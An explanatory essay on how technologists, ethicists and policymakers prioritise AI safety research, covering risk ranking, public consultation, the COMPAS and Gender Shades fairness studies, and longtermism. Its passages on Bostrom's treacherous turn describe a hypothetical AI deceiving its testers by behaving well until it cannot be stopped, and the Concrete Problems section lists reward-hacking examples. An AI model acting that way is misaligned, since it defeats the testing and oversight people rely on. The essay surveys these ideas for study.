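# What technologists, ethicists and policymakers want from AI safety research, and how the public has been consulted

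## The groups involved and what it means to have a priority

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. The harms range from hiring software that marks down women's applications to the extinction of humanity, and people who agree that AI can be dangerous often disagree about which dangers should come first for researchers, funding and legislation. Most of that argument is among technical safety researchers, AI ethics researchers, moral philosophers and policymakers. Governments also ask the public for its views, and what they can learn varies a good deal with the method they use.

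### The four groups

Technical safety researchers use experiments, engineering and mathematics to study how to make AI systems reliable, controllable and faithful to what people want from them. Most of them trained in computer science or mathematics, and they work for AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and a few government institutes. They ask, for example, whether a user can trick a model into dropping its safeguards, what a model's internal calculations represent, and whether a system that behaved well in training will still do so in new conditions. They publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared safety papers with ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone, so they gathered part of their collection from the websites of 35 laboratories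 and researchers.

AI ethics researchers study bias, accountability, labour, privacy and other social harms of AI systems. They ask, for example, whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with some groups than with others, how a person can appeal against a program's decision, and what conditions are like for the workers who label training data. Many come from social science, law or the study of how people use computers, though some are computer scientists who try to define and measure unfairness mathematically. A large share work at universities. Their two main conferences, one on AI, Ethics, and Society and the other on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, both date from 2018. In the 3,555 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected, the ethics side dealt largely with injustice and harms that AI already causes, and the safety side with risks that future AI capabilities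 might create. But the two fields overlapped considerably. Both study how to explain a system's decisions, why benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) can mislead, and how a system might learn what people value.

Newspapers and companies use the word "ethicist" for both AI ethics researchers and moral philosophers. Moral philosophers study what is right or valuable and apply it to AI, asking, for instance, which values a system should follow or whether people could wrong the system itself. They trained in philosophy, mostly work in universities, and rely more on argument than on fieldwork. The two groups often disagree. Some philosophers hold to longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Some AI ethics researchers respond with the distraction argument, which holds that focusing on human extinction draws attention and money away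 from people whom AI harms now, for example through bias. Fear of extinction is therefore found among ethicists as well as engineers, and it owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) identifies his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as one of the roots of safety research.

Policymakers are the legislators, ministers, officials and regulators who set or carry out public policy. They are more often trained in law, economics or public administration than in computing. They want to know what a law could require, who would enforce it and what it would cost. They depend on others for technical knowledge, and Aaronson and Moreno (2025) point out in *Lost in Translation* that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed or invested in AI and so often have a direct interest in the rules. The evidence policymakers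 need may also not exist. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the comparison of safety and ethics papers, lists affiliations with a philosophy department, a software department and the AI company Google DeepMind. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, of whom 32 gave their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (social science and empirical work on fairness), 25 as governance and 10 as philosophy or ethical theory. Of the 93, 77 identified with more than one area. That share is probably higher than in the whole field, since most of the recruiting took place through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together. The sample also included only seven people from industry and two from government. Co-authorship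 across safety and ethics is less common. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and that a handful of authors accounted for much of the contact between them.

### Four terms

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers, its users or people at large intend or value. If a traveller asks an AI assistant for the cheapest flight to Rome and it books one with a nineteen-hour stop on the way, it has followed the request literally but missed what the traveller wanted. If it steers the traveller towards an airline that pays the assistant's maker a commission, it serves its designer at the user's expense, so whether to call it aligned depends on whose wishes count. Roytburg and Miller write that safety and ethics researchers both warn that alignment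 gets too little investment, but disagree about what it is or ought to be.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who worry about this risk treat an existential catastrophe as different from even a very large disaster because the loss would be permanent.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a stricter definition, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A firm has a small version of the problem if it hands its payroll to a program and then dismisses every clerk who could do the job by hand. The program makes mistakes, but nobody dares switch it off because the staff would go unpaid. This example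 fits an argument in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes of varying severity, including some less severe than extinction, such as humanity surviving but being marginalized. Bengio and colleagues report that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly.

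A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, when newer models overtake it. A law about frontier models therefore applies to a changing set of products, unless its drafters define them by some other measure, such as the computing power used in training.

### What "priority" can mean

Someone who calls a danger a priority may mean that it would do great damage, that it is likely to happen, that more work would greatly reduce it, or that hardly anyone is working on it. Dangers can rank differently on these four measures, and speakers seldom say which one they mean.

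Researchers often measure risk by multiplying likelihood by severity. Bo and colleagues used this definition when they asked respondents to rate the risk in four scenarios. Respondents rated human extinction and biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring as riskier than the other two scenarios, with little difference between researchers from different areas. Bo and colleagues also asked how likely it was that each harm had already appeared. On a five-point scale, biased decisions averaged 3.07 and extinction 1.26. Two dangers with similar risk ratings can therefore worry people for quite different reasons, which the combined score doesn't show.

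The other two meanings come in when somebody has a researcher or a sum of money to place. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organisation that advises people on choosing careers for their social benefit, breaks the good that one extra person does into three factors:

good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in effort) × (percentage increase in effort ÷ extra person)

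The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness. When risks are compared, likelihood is counted under scale, as part of the expected size of the harm. Neglectedness matters partly because one more person adds 2% to the effort on a problem that has 50 people working on it, but only 0.1% on a problem that has 1,000. It also matters because of diminishing returns, since the first people to arrive take the best opportunities and later arrivals find less to do.

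A hypothetical example shows how the ranking can reverse. In an invented country, faulty software wrongly stops welfare payments every year, and 20,000 people each lose the equivalent of a year's income. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an AI system running the electricity grid will fail so badly that 50 million people each lose a year's income. A thousand people work on the first problem and 50 on the second. Doubling the effort on each problem would remove 30% of the first harm but only 1% of the second. The table measures harm in lost years of income and assumes that each additional worker contributes equally.

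| Criterion | Stopped payments | Grid failure | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage if it happens | 20,000 | 50,000,000 | Grid failure |
| Likelihood in a given year | Certain | 1 in 1,000 | Stopped payments |
| Likelihood times damage | 20,000 | 50,000 | Grid failure |
| Yearly harm removed by doubling the effort | 6,000 | 500 | Stopped payments |
| People already at work | 1,000 | 50 | Grid failure (more neglected) |
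| Yearly harm removed by one extra person | 6 | 10 | Grid failure |

Two well-informed people could accept every number in this table and still recommend opposite things. They may well disagree about the numbers too. If the chance of grid failure is 1 in 2,000, its expected harm is 25,000. That is still the larger of the two harms, but an extra person would reduce it by only 5 and would do more good working on the payments. Nobody can tell by observation whether the chance of an event that has never happened is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, whereas an official can count complaints about the faulty software.

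80,000 Hours attaches some caveats to the method. Neglect is a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons, and ageing research attracts few people partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. Narrow problems also tend to rank above broad ones, as malaria does above global health, so an advocate can move a cause up the list by defining it more narrowly. Judgements of scale also depend on values. A longtermist who thought the grid failure might end civilisation would count everyone who could have lived afterwards, which would outweigh any figure in the payments column.

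The table also leaves out who bears the losses, which matters a great deal to AI ethics researchers. If nearly all of the 20,000 people losing their incomes belonged to one poor minority, many people would call that an injustice and a reason to act at once, however the totals compared. A minister may also owe something to people whom the government's own software has harmed, and a sum of expected losses does not include that obligation.

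### Three ways of asking the public

In a written consultation, a public body invites people to send in comments or answer set questions. Anyone may reply, but few people hear of the invitation and fewer have time to respond. In May 2019 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which advised the British government, asked for evidence about bias in decisions made with algorithms. The CDEI (2019) counted 52 responses: 21 from industry, 16 from academics, 10 from civil society, two from public bodies and three from others. None came from the general public, as the few individuals who replied were all academics or worked in relevant industries.

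Self-selection bias arises when people who choose to answer differ from those who do not. Research cited in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* finds that open invitations draw disproportionately on people who are older, male, well-educated, affluent, white and urban. Strength of feeling also affects who responds. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 strongly oppose a plan and the rest do not mind it. If one in ten opponents writes to the council, and one in a thousand of the others, the council receives 100 letters against the plan and 99 from everybody else. About half the letters oppose the plan, although only 1% of the city does. Collecting more letters would not correct this if opponents remained 100 times as likely to write.

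The mix of respondents can also vary a lot between consultations. Individuals sent 74% of the 326 comments that a United States agency received in 2024 on openly released AI models, by Aaronson and Moreno's count, whereas academics sent 57.5% of the 73 responses to a Colombian consultation on adopting AI ethically. A written consultation can supply arguments, technical detail and early warning of who will object and why, but it cannot show what share of the public holds a view.

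A deliberative panel is a group of citizens who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Organisers usually pick them by lot, and the OECD describes a two-stage draw as best practice. Organisers first send between 2,000 and 30,000 invitations to a random sample of the population. They then draw again from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, gender, location and income. People decide for themselves whether to accept, and the second draw corrects only for the traits the organisers measure, so people who distrust the government or find AI dull may still be missing. Panels are also slow and expensive, and they involve few people. Their results show what a varied group of citizens concludes after learning about a question, which may differ from what the public thinks today.

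A representative survey puts the same questions to a random sample, often of a thousand people or more, to estimate how opinion divides in the whole population. Most people in a random sample never take part, a problem pollsters call non-response (Pew Research Center, 2018). Pollsters know a good deal about who tends to refuse and can adjust for it, but they know much less about who volunteers for opt-in surveys, which are usually online. In the summer of 2021, Pew gave the same questionnaire to three opt-in panels and three randomly recruited panels, 29,937 American adults in all, and found the opt-in panels about half as accurate (*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*). Even a good survey mostly records existing opinions, and many respondents may be considering a subject like loss of control for the first time.

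## Two research programmes take shape, 2014 to 2018

The safety and ethics programmes began to take shape in 2014. Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* by July, and in December computer scientists met in Montreal for the first of a series of workshops on fairness in machine learning (AI that learns from data rather than following rules a programmer wrote). By 2018 each programme had its own problems and test cases, and some idea of what progress would look like.

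### Bostrom's argument

The book is long, but its central argument has only a few steps. An argument map, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out the premises. Its conclusion is that an explosive growth of machine intelligence is a serious possibility, and that a plausible default outcome is the extinction of human civilisation. In plain words:

1. Engineers may build a machine that outdoes people at almost every intellectual task, perhaps quite suddenly, because a capable machine could improve itself.
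2. Such a machine would have the means to bring any resources on Earth under its control, people included.
3. Its intelligence would not determine its goals. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
4. Whatever its final goal, certain intermediate goals would probably help, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources (the instrumental convergence thesis).
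5. Unless its final goal protected people in the right way, it would therefore be likely to take what people need to live.

The machine in this story takes the resources because they are useful, not because it hates anybody. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, treats the orthogonality thesis as central and finds that Bostrom's defence of it differs little from one he had published a couple of years earlier.

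Orthogonality shows only that a clever machine could have a harmful goal. One reason to expect that it would is that goals are hard to write down. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Once it is clever enough, it finds a surer method and implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain.

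Bostrom argues that engineers could not rely on testing to show that an AI is safe, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. An AI that is too weak to get its way has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, so it behaves well in every test and strikes only when nobody can stop it. He describes a period in which smarter cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots do less unintended damage. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer, but this holds only while systems are weak. The AI need not care about its own survival, since it might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way so that its engineers put more trust in a successor with similar goals.

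Another post from Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) warned that the treacherous turn has "profound epistemic costs", though Bostrom might still be right. If a safe AI and a scheming one would both pass the same test, engineers learn very little from a pass, and it is hard to say what observation could show that the worry was mistaken.

### The 2015 open letter

A much broader group came together in 2015 around an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the agenda behind the letter, drawing on suggestions from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI. Stuart Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, Daniel Dewey worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Max Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation.

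Much of the agenda has nothing to do with superintelligence. Its short-term half covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. The economic questions include which jobs machines will take over and what policies would help the people who lose them. Liability is one of the legal questions, because if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths on American roads each year, the makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". The computer science comes under four headings. Verification is about whether engineers built the system correctly, validity is about whether it was the right system to build, security is about keeping out people who would manipulate it, and control is about whether anyone can still correct it once it is running.

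Validity is a separate problem because a proof that a system meets its specification is worth little if the specification is wrong. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

The long-term half uses the same headings for systems that might surpass people at most intellectual tasks, and it turns Bostrom's worries into research topics. For example, a system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid being switched off, so researchers could look for "corrigible" designs that lack this tendency. The case for funding such work is more modest than Bostrom's. Russell and colleagues compare the research to home insurance, which makes sense as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. They quote an expert panel of 2008–09 that was sceptical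 of an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research. A computer scientist could therefore sign the letter while thinking *Superintelligence* far-fetched.

The agenda's examples of legal and ethical topics include autonomous weapons, privacy and the duties of computer scientists, but not discrimination by software. Race, class and gender come up only in a remark about who might lose from automation.

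### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), the paper that did most to make safety look like ordinary machine learning. It is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and its main example is a robot that cleans offices. Although one author, Paul Christiano, had a grant from a Future of Life Institute programme, the paper avoids focusing on superintelligence, on the ground that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

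Engineers train such a robot with a reward function, a formula that scores what it does, and the robot learns whatever behaviour raises the score. The paper sorts five problems by their cause.

A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, an example of a *negative side effect*. The engineer can penalise broken vases, but rooms contain too many fragile things to list. Penalising every change to the room doesn't work either, because the robot would then resist changes that people make. A better idea is to penalise differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This can still go wrong, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box could cause harm.

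*Reward hacking.* If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can shut off its cameras. If it earns reward for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. If an engineer notices that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and rewards the use of bleach, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Amodei and colleagues also cited a real case, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

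*Scalable oversight.* A user could best judge the robot's work by inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for each of thousands of training runs. The robot has to learn from signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and still do the right thing when those signs don't show what to do. For example, it should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone.

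*Safe exploration.* A learning robot has to try things out. A cleaning robot can safely try different mopping strokes, but it shouldn't push a wet mop into an electrical socket. An engineer can write a fixed rule that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, but a system that runs a power grid could cause too many kinds of disaster to write a rule against each.

*Distributional shift* occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. A cleaning robot trained on factory floors may use chemicals that ruin an office, and one that has never encountered a pet may try to wash it with soap. The danger is greater because learning systems are often as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Some of the authors had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings and then used on noisy speech.

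A philosophical worry had become a set of engineering problems that a student with a simulator could start on immediately. For instance, the student could scatter vases at random and check whether a robot learnt to avoid them without being told to. Anyone could see whether a method worked. People who disagreed about superintelligence could use the same results, and a solution would be useful even if Bostrom was wrong about it.

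Some of the original worry dropped out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", though. Deception, which is central to the treacherous turn, gets only a brief mention in a passage on "trip wires", weaknesses planted deliberately to reveal when a system is cheating. Amodei and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and avoid it. They leave the problem of switching off a system that resists to other papers. They define an accident by what the designer had in mind, which excludes harm to others from a system that does exactly what its designer wants. Near the end, they list fairness, privacy and misuse among related problems that they call urgent and promising. The question of whose wishes a system ought to serve was left to moral philosophers.

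How much the omission of deception matters depends on how AI develops. Amodei and colleagues expected the same basic difficulties to become more important as systems improved. If they were right, practice on weak systems prepares researchers for strong ones. Bostrom expected that methods that had always worked would at some point begin to backfire. The simple systems of 2016 could not have planned a treacherous turn, so no experiment with them could show who was right.

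Other researchers took up the engineering version. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small simulated test worlds. Two learning algorithms earned high visible reward there but failed wherever that reward differed from what the designer wanted, as expected, since they had no means of telling the two apart. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a landmark and describes a method that partly avoids side effects by treating the reward function as incomplete. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) linked the law and ethics section of the 2015 priorities to the problem of AI that must serve several parties at once. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that later researchers also widened "safety" to include monitoring and effects on whole systems.

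### The fairness workshops and the COMPAS dispute

The Montreal workshop took place on 12 December 2014, as part of a large machine learning conference. *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the programme by Hardt and Barocas, described growing anxiety about automated decisions in employment, healthcare, education and policing. It also cited a White House review from that year, which raised the concern that decisions based on large data sets could discriminate even when nobody intended it. The subject was still new. In *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a blog post about the day, the data scientist mathbabe recalls that when she left a job in 2011 to study these questions, nobody else seemed to be considering them.

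In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that would occupy the field for years. It examined COMPAS, one of the risk scores that American courts use in decisions such as how much bail to set. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions. ProPublica reported that Northpointe would not disclose the exact calculation.

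The reporters could still check the scores against what happened later. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. They kept only the people scored before trial, and searched court and jail records for new offences within two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk". The table gives their results for black and white defendants, with "reoffended" meaning booked into jail for a new crime.

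| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |

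ProPublica concentrated on the errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk score was right about equally often for both groups, so a judge could read it the same way for either. Both sides' calculations were correct. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in The Washington Post (2016) that the two sides disagreed over "a subtle ethical question" about what fairness means.

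### Why the fairness measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. Her proof rests on one equation, which holds for any group of people and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
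- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who get a low-risk label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk label.

The equation follows from counting. The number of people who reoffend, minus those the prediction misses, is the number of correct high-risk labels. The PPV then determines how many high-risk labels are wrong, and dividing these by the number of people who never reoffend gives the FPR.

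Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 2,000 people, A and B. Its PPV is 0.8 in both groups, so it works equally well for both in Northpointe's sense. Its FNR is also the same in both, at 0.3. Half of group A and a fifth of group B reoffend.

| | Group A (p = 50%) | Group B (p = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correct high-risk labels (70% of these) | 700 | 280 |
| All high-risk labels (correct labels ÷ 0.8) | 875 | 350 |
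| Wrong high-risk labels | 175 | 70 |
| People who do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | about 4.4% |

Someone in group A who will never reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B. The calculation doesn't include race or anything like it, and the gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates. A more accurate tool would lower the false positive rates for both groups without changing the ratio between them. With a PPV of 0.95, for example, the rates fall to about 3.7% and 0.9%.

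An engineer can remove the gap in false positive rates by accepting a worse result on another measure. One way is to label fewer people in group A as high-risk until its false positive rate also falls to 4.4%. If the PPV stays at 0.8, the tool then misses 82.5% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 30% of group B's. Another way is to label more people in group B as high-risk until both false positive rates are 17.5%. A high-risk label in group B would then be right only half the time, which would give a judge who knew this a reason to treat the label differently for each group. In the Florida data, where the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates by the first method would mean missing around 70% of black reoffenders.

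Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions: a score should mean the same in every group, the average score of people who reoffend should be the same in every group, and so should the average score of people who do not. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close to meeting all three only if one of those situations nearly holds. The theorem also applies to judges' own estimates of risk, so returning to them from software would not avoid the problem.

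How the tool is set determines who is harmed by its mistakes. Some harmless defendants stay in jail, some people become victims of someone whom a court released, and some defendants get a label that means something different for them than for others. The number of people in each group can be calculated, but deciding how many needless detentions one prevented crime is worth requires a value judgement. The estimates that Chouldechova cites, which treat a missed reoffender as anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, already contain such a judgement. The answer also depends on how the label is used. A false positive harms a defendant if a high score leads to a longer sentence, but some agencies use scores to decide who gets help, and there it may be a benefit. Chouldechova concludes that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

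The base rates are also open to dispute, because the data record arrests, which are a proxy for crime much as visible dirt is a proxy for a dirty office. In the figures Chouldechova quotes, police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes. If they catch offenders in one group more often, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing.

Even so, she wanted better risk scores and did not oppose their use. She pointed to a large literature in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement.

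In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Barenstein (2019) found that the reporters had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting the mistake cut the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed the predictive values. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the finding that started the argument still held. By then the Florida records had become perhaps the most widely used data set in fairness research, and most researchers had used them uncorrected.

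### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), published at the new Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, also became a model for the field. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. They suspected that the usual test photographs hid a problem, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection and 86.2% of another.

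So they built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin tones and their high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale. They classified people by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and cover many shades. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new collection, compared with less than 8% of each of the two older ones.

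The products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. An overall error rate can easily obscure a gap like that. If a product is wrong about 35% of darker-skinned women and 1% of everyone else, and darker-skinned women make up 5% of the test photographs, its overall error rate is only 2.7%.

Buolamwini and Gebru point out most of the study's limits themselves. The products recognised only two genders, so the test did too. The portraits were well lit and posed, unlike the pictures such software analyses in a street or a shop. Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from identifying them, which is what police use face recognition for.

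Unlike the conflict over COMPAS, this problem is not mathematically impossible to fix. A photograph usually contains enough information to do the task well for everybody, and a company could close most of the gap with better training data and cameras. But equal accuracy would not settle how people should use the software. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation of 100 American police departments, which found that officers were more likely to stop African Americans and run face recognition searches on them, a pattern that a more accurate product would not change.

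### What counted as evidence and success

Bostrom worked with arguments and imagined cases because nobody could observe a superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues wanted experiments with fairly precise criteria for success, such as a cleaning robot that avoided vases in a room it had never seen, or a speech recogniser that could detect when its output was unreliable. The results were about small systems, and their value for larger ones depended on the belief that the same problems would carry over.

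Ethics researchers had court files and photographs, and could count the people a system had misclassified. Their evidence was about products already on sale, and outsiders could check it, as Barenstein did. They found success harder to define. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to build "genuinely fair, transparent and accountable" software, which requires much more than a low error rate. Chouldechova wanted tools shown not to harm one group more than another in the setting where they were used, and Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one measure of fairness over another.

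Different standards of evidence divided the two programmes and contributed to their later disputes. Safety researchers could not wait for court records of a catastrophe, because by then it would be too late to prevent it. Ethics researchers who had data on 805 wrongly labelled defendants had little reason to give priority to a danger that nobody had yet seen. But identifying those defendants did not help them unless a court changed how it used the score, and researchers could not make a court do that. By the fifth fairness workshop, FAT/ML (2018), held in Stockholm in July 2018, the organisers were inviting policymakers as well as researchers.

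## What moral philosophers ask of AI safety research

Neither research programme could settle by experiment how to weigh a possible catastrophe against a wrongful detention today, or whose wishes a well-behaved machine should serve. Philosophers were already writing about the value of the far future before either programme existed. Around 2020 they turned to how to choose values for AI, and some have since asked whether a moral machine would be safe for people, and whether the measures that keep people safe might wrong the machine.

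### How much do future people count?

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how many people could live if humanity spread far beyond Earth. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) takes two figures from him, about 10²³ and 10³⁸ future beings. The larger figure assumes that computers could run human-like minds. The case for longtermism also works with much smaller numbers. If humanity lasts another million years, with 10 billion births a century, 100 trillion more people will be born. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save an expected 100 million lives. With 10²³ future people, lowering the chance by one in ten trillion would be worth more than saving everyone alive today.

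Two Oxford philosophers brought the argument to a wide audience. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, the highest of any danger he considered. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill added that AI could lock in one set of values for a very long time, which might be a lasting loss even if everyone survived.

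Ord's figure is a personal judgement. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to break such judgements into smaller estimates. They describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If neither happens, powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that lack such goals. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of working, supposing the earlier ones have failed, gets a 6% chance of destruction. Someone who gives each a 20% chance gets 41%.

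Those probabilities are large, but a single donor or researcher changes them only very slightly, and critics distrust arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous prize. Bostrom himself illustrated this problem in 2009 with a story about an unarmed mugger who asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises a fabulous reward tomorrow. Pascal doubts him, so the mugger raises the reward until handing over the wallet seems worthwhile. A theory that implies Pascal should hand it over seems to be flawed.

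Defenders, including Hayden Wilkinson in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022), reply that ignoring small probabilities also has odd results. For example, imagine that a woman is certain to save some lives. She always accepts a chance 99% as large if she could then save ten times as many people. Each swap looks sensible, but after 2,000 of them she has exchanged a certainty for a chance of about one in 540 million. To avoid this outcome, she has to turn down one of the swaps, and it is hard to say which.

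David Thorstad accepts the method of expected value but disputes the calculations. In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023) he considers a world where the risk of extinction is the same, r, in every century. Surviving the present century is then worth 1/r centuries on average, counting the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. The expected gain is the product of the two, which is f centuries whatever the value of r, so even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century of human life. The value is astronomical again if the risk falls steeply in later centuries.

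| Expected centuries of survival | Risk of 20% in every century | Risk of 20% this century, 0.01% in each later one |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | 4 | 8,000 |
| If people halve this century's risk | 4.5 | 9,000 |
| Gain | 0.5 | 1,000 |

Longtermists therefore tend to hold that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period. Ord expects the danger to be temporary, and some hope that well-aligned AI would help to end it. Thorstad answers that the risk would have to fall soon and very far for the longtermist argument to work, and he finds the usual reasons for expecting this weak. Much of the longtermist case for AI safety thus depends on a forecast about the centuries after this one, which is harder to check than a forecast about AI.

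A related worry is that nobody can foresee the distant effects of their acts. D'Alessandro retells an argument by Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill that starts from how easily everyday acts change who exists. Someone who holds up traffic for a minute may change when a couple conceives, so that a different child is born, with different descendants. If an act is right only when its consequences are best "perhaps until the end of history", as the philosopher Alan Hájek summarises one standard view, it is hard to see how anyone could know which acts are right. The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad and cancel out, whereas the effect of extinction is predictable and permanent. This reply works better for deflecting an asteroid than for AI research, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, which could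 bring dangerous systems sooner.

Other critics think living people have a stronger claim than people who might one day exist. Many hold that there is strong reason not to create a miserable person but little or no reason to create a happy one, and that therefore failing to create 100 trillion people wrongs none of them. But extinction would also kill the living, so a person can reject longtermism and still want money for AI safety. If Ord's estimate of one in ten is right, a project that cut the risk by a thousandth of its size would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation.

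Longtermism changes how much else to give up to lower existential risk. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. Someone who counts only people alive today would hesitate to accept even a fifty-year delay to a technology that might cure diseases, since many of those people would be dead by then. AI ethics researchers have a further complaint, the distraction argument.

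### Whose values should AI follow?

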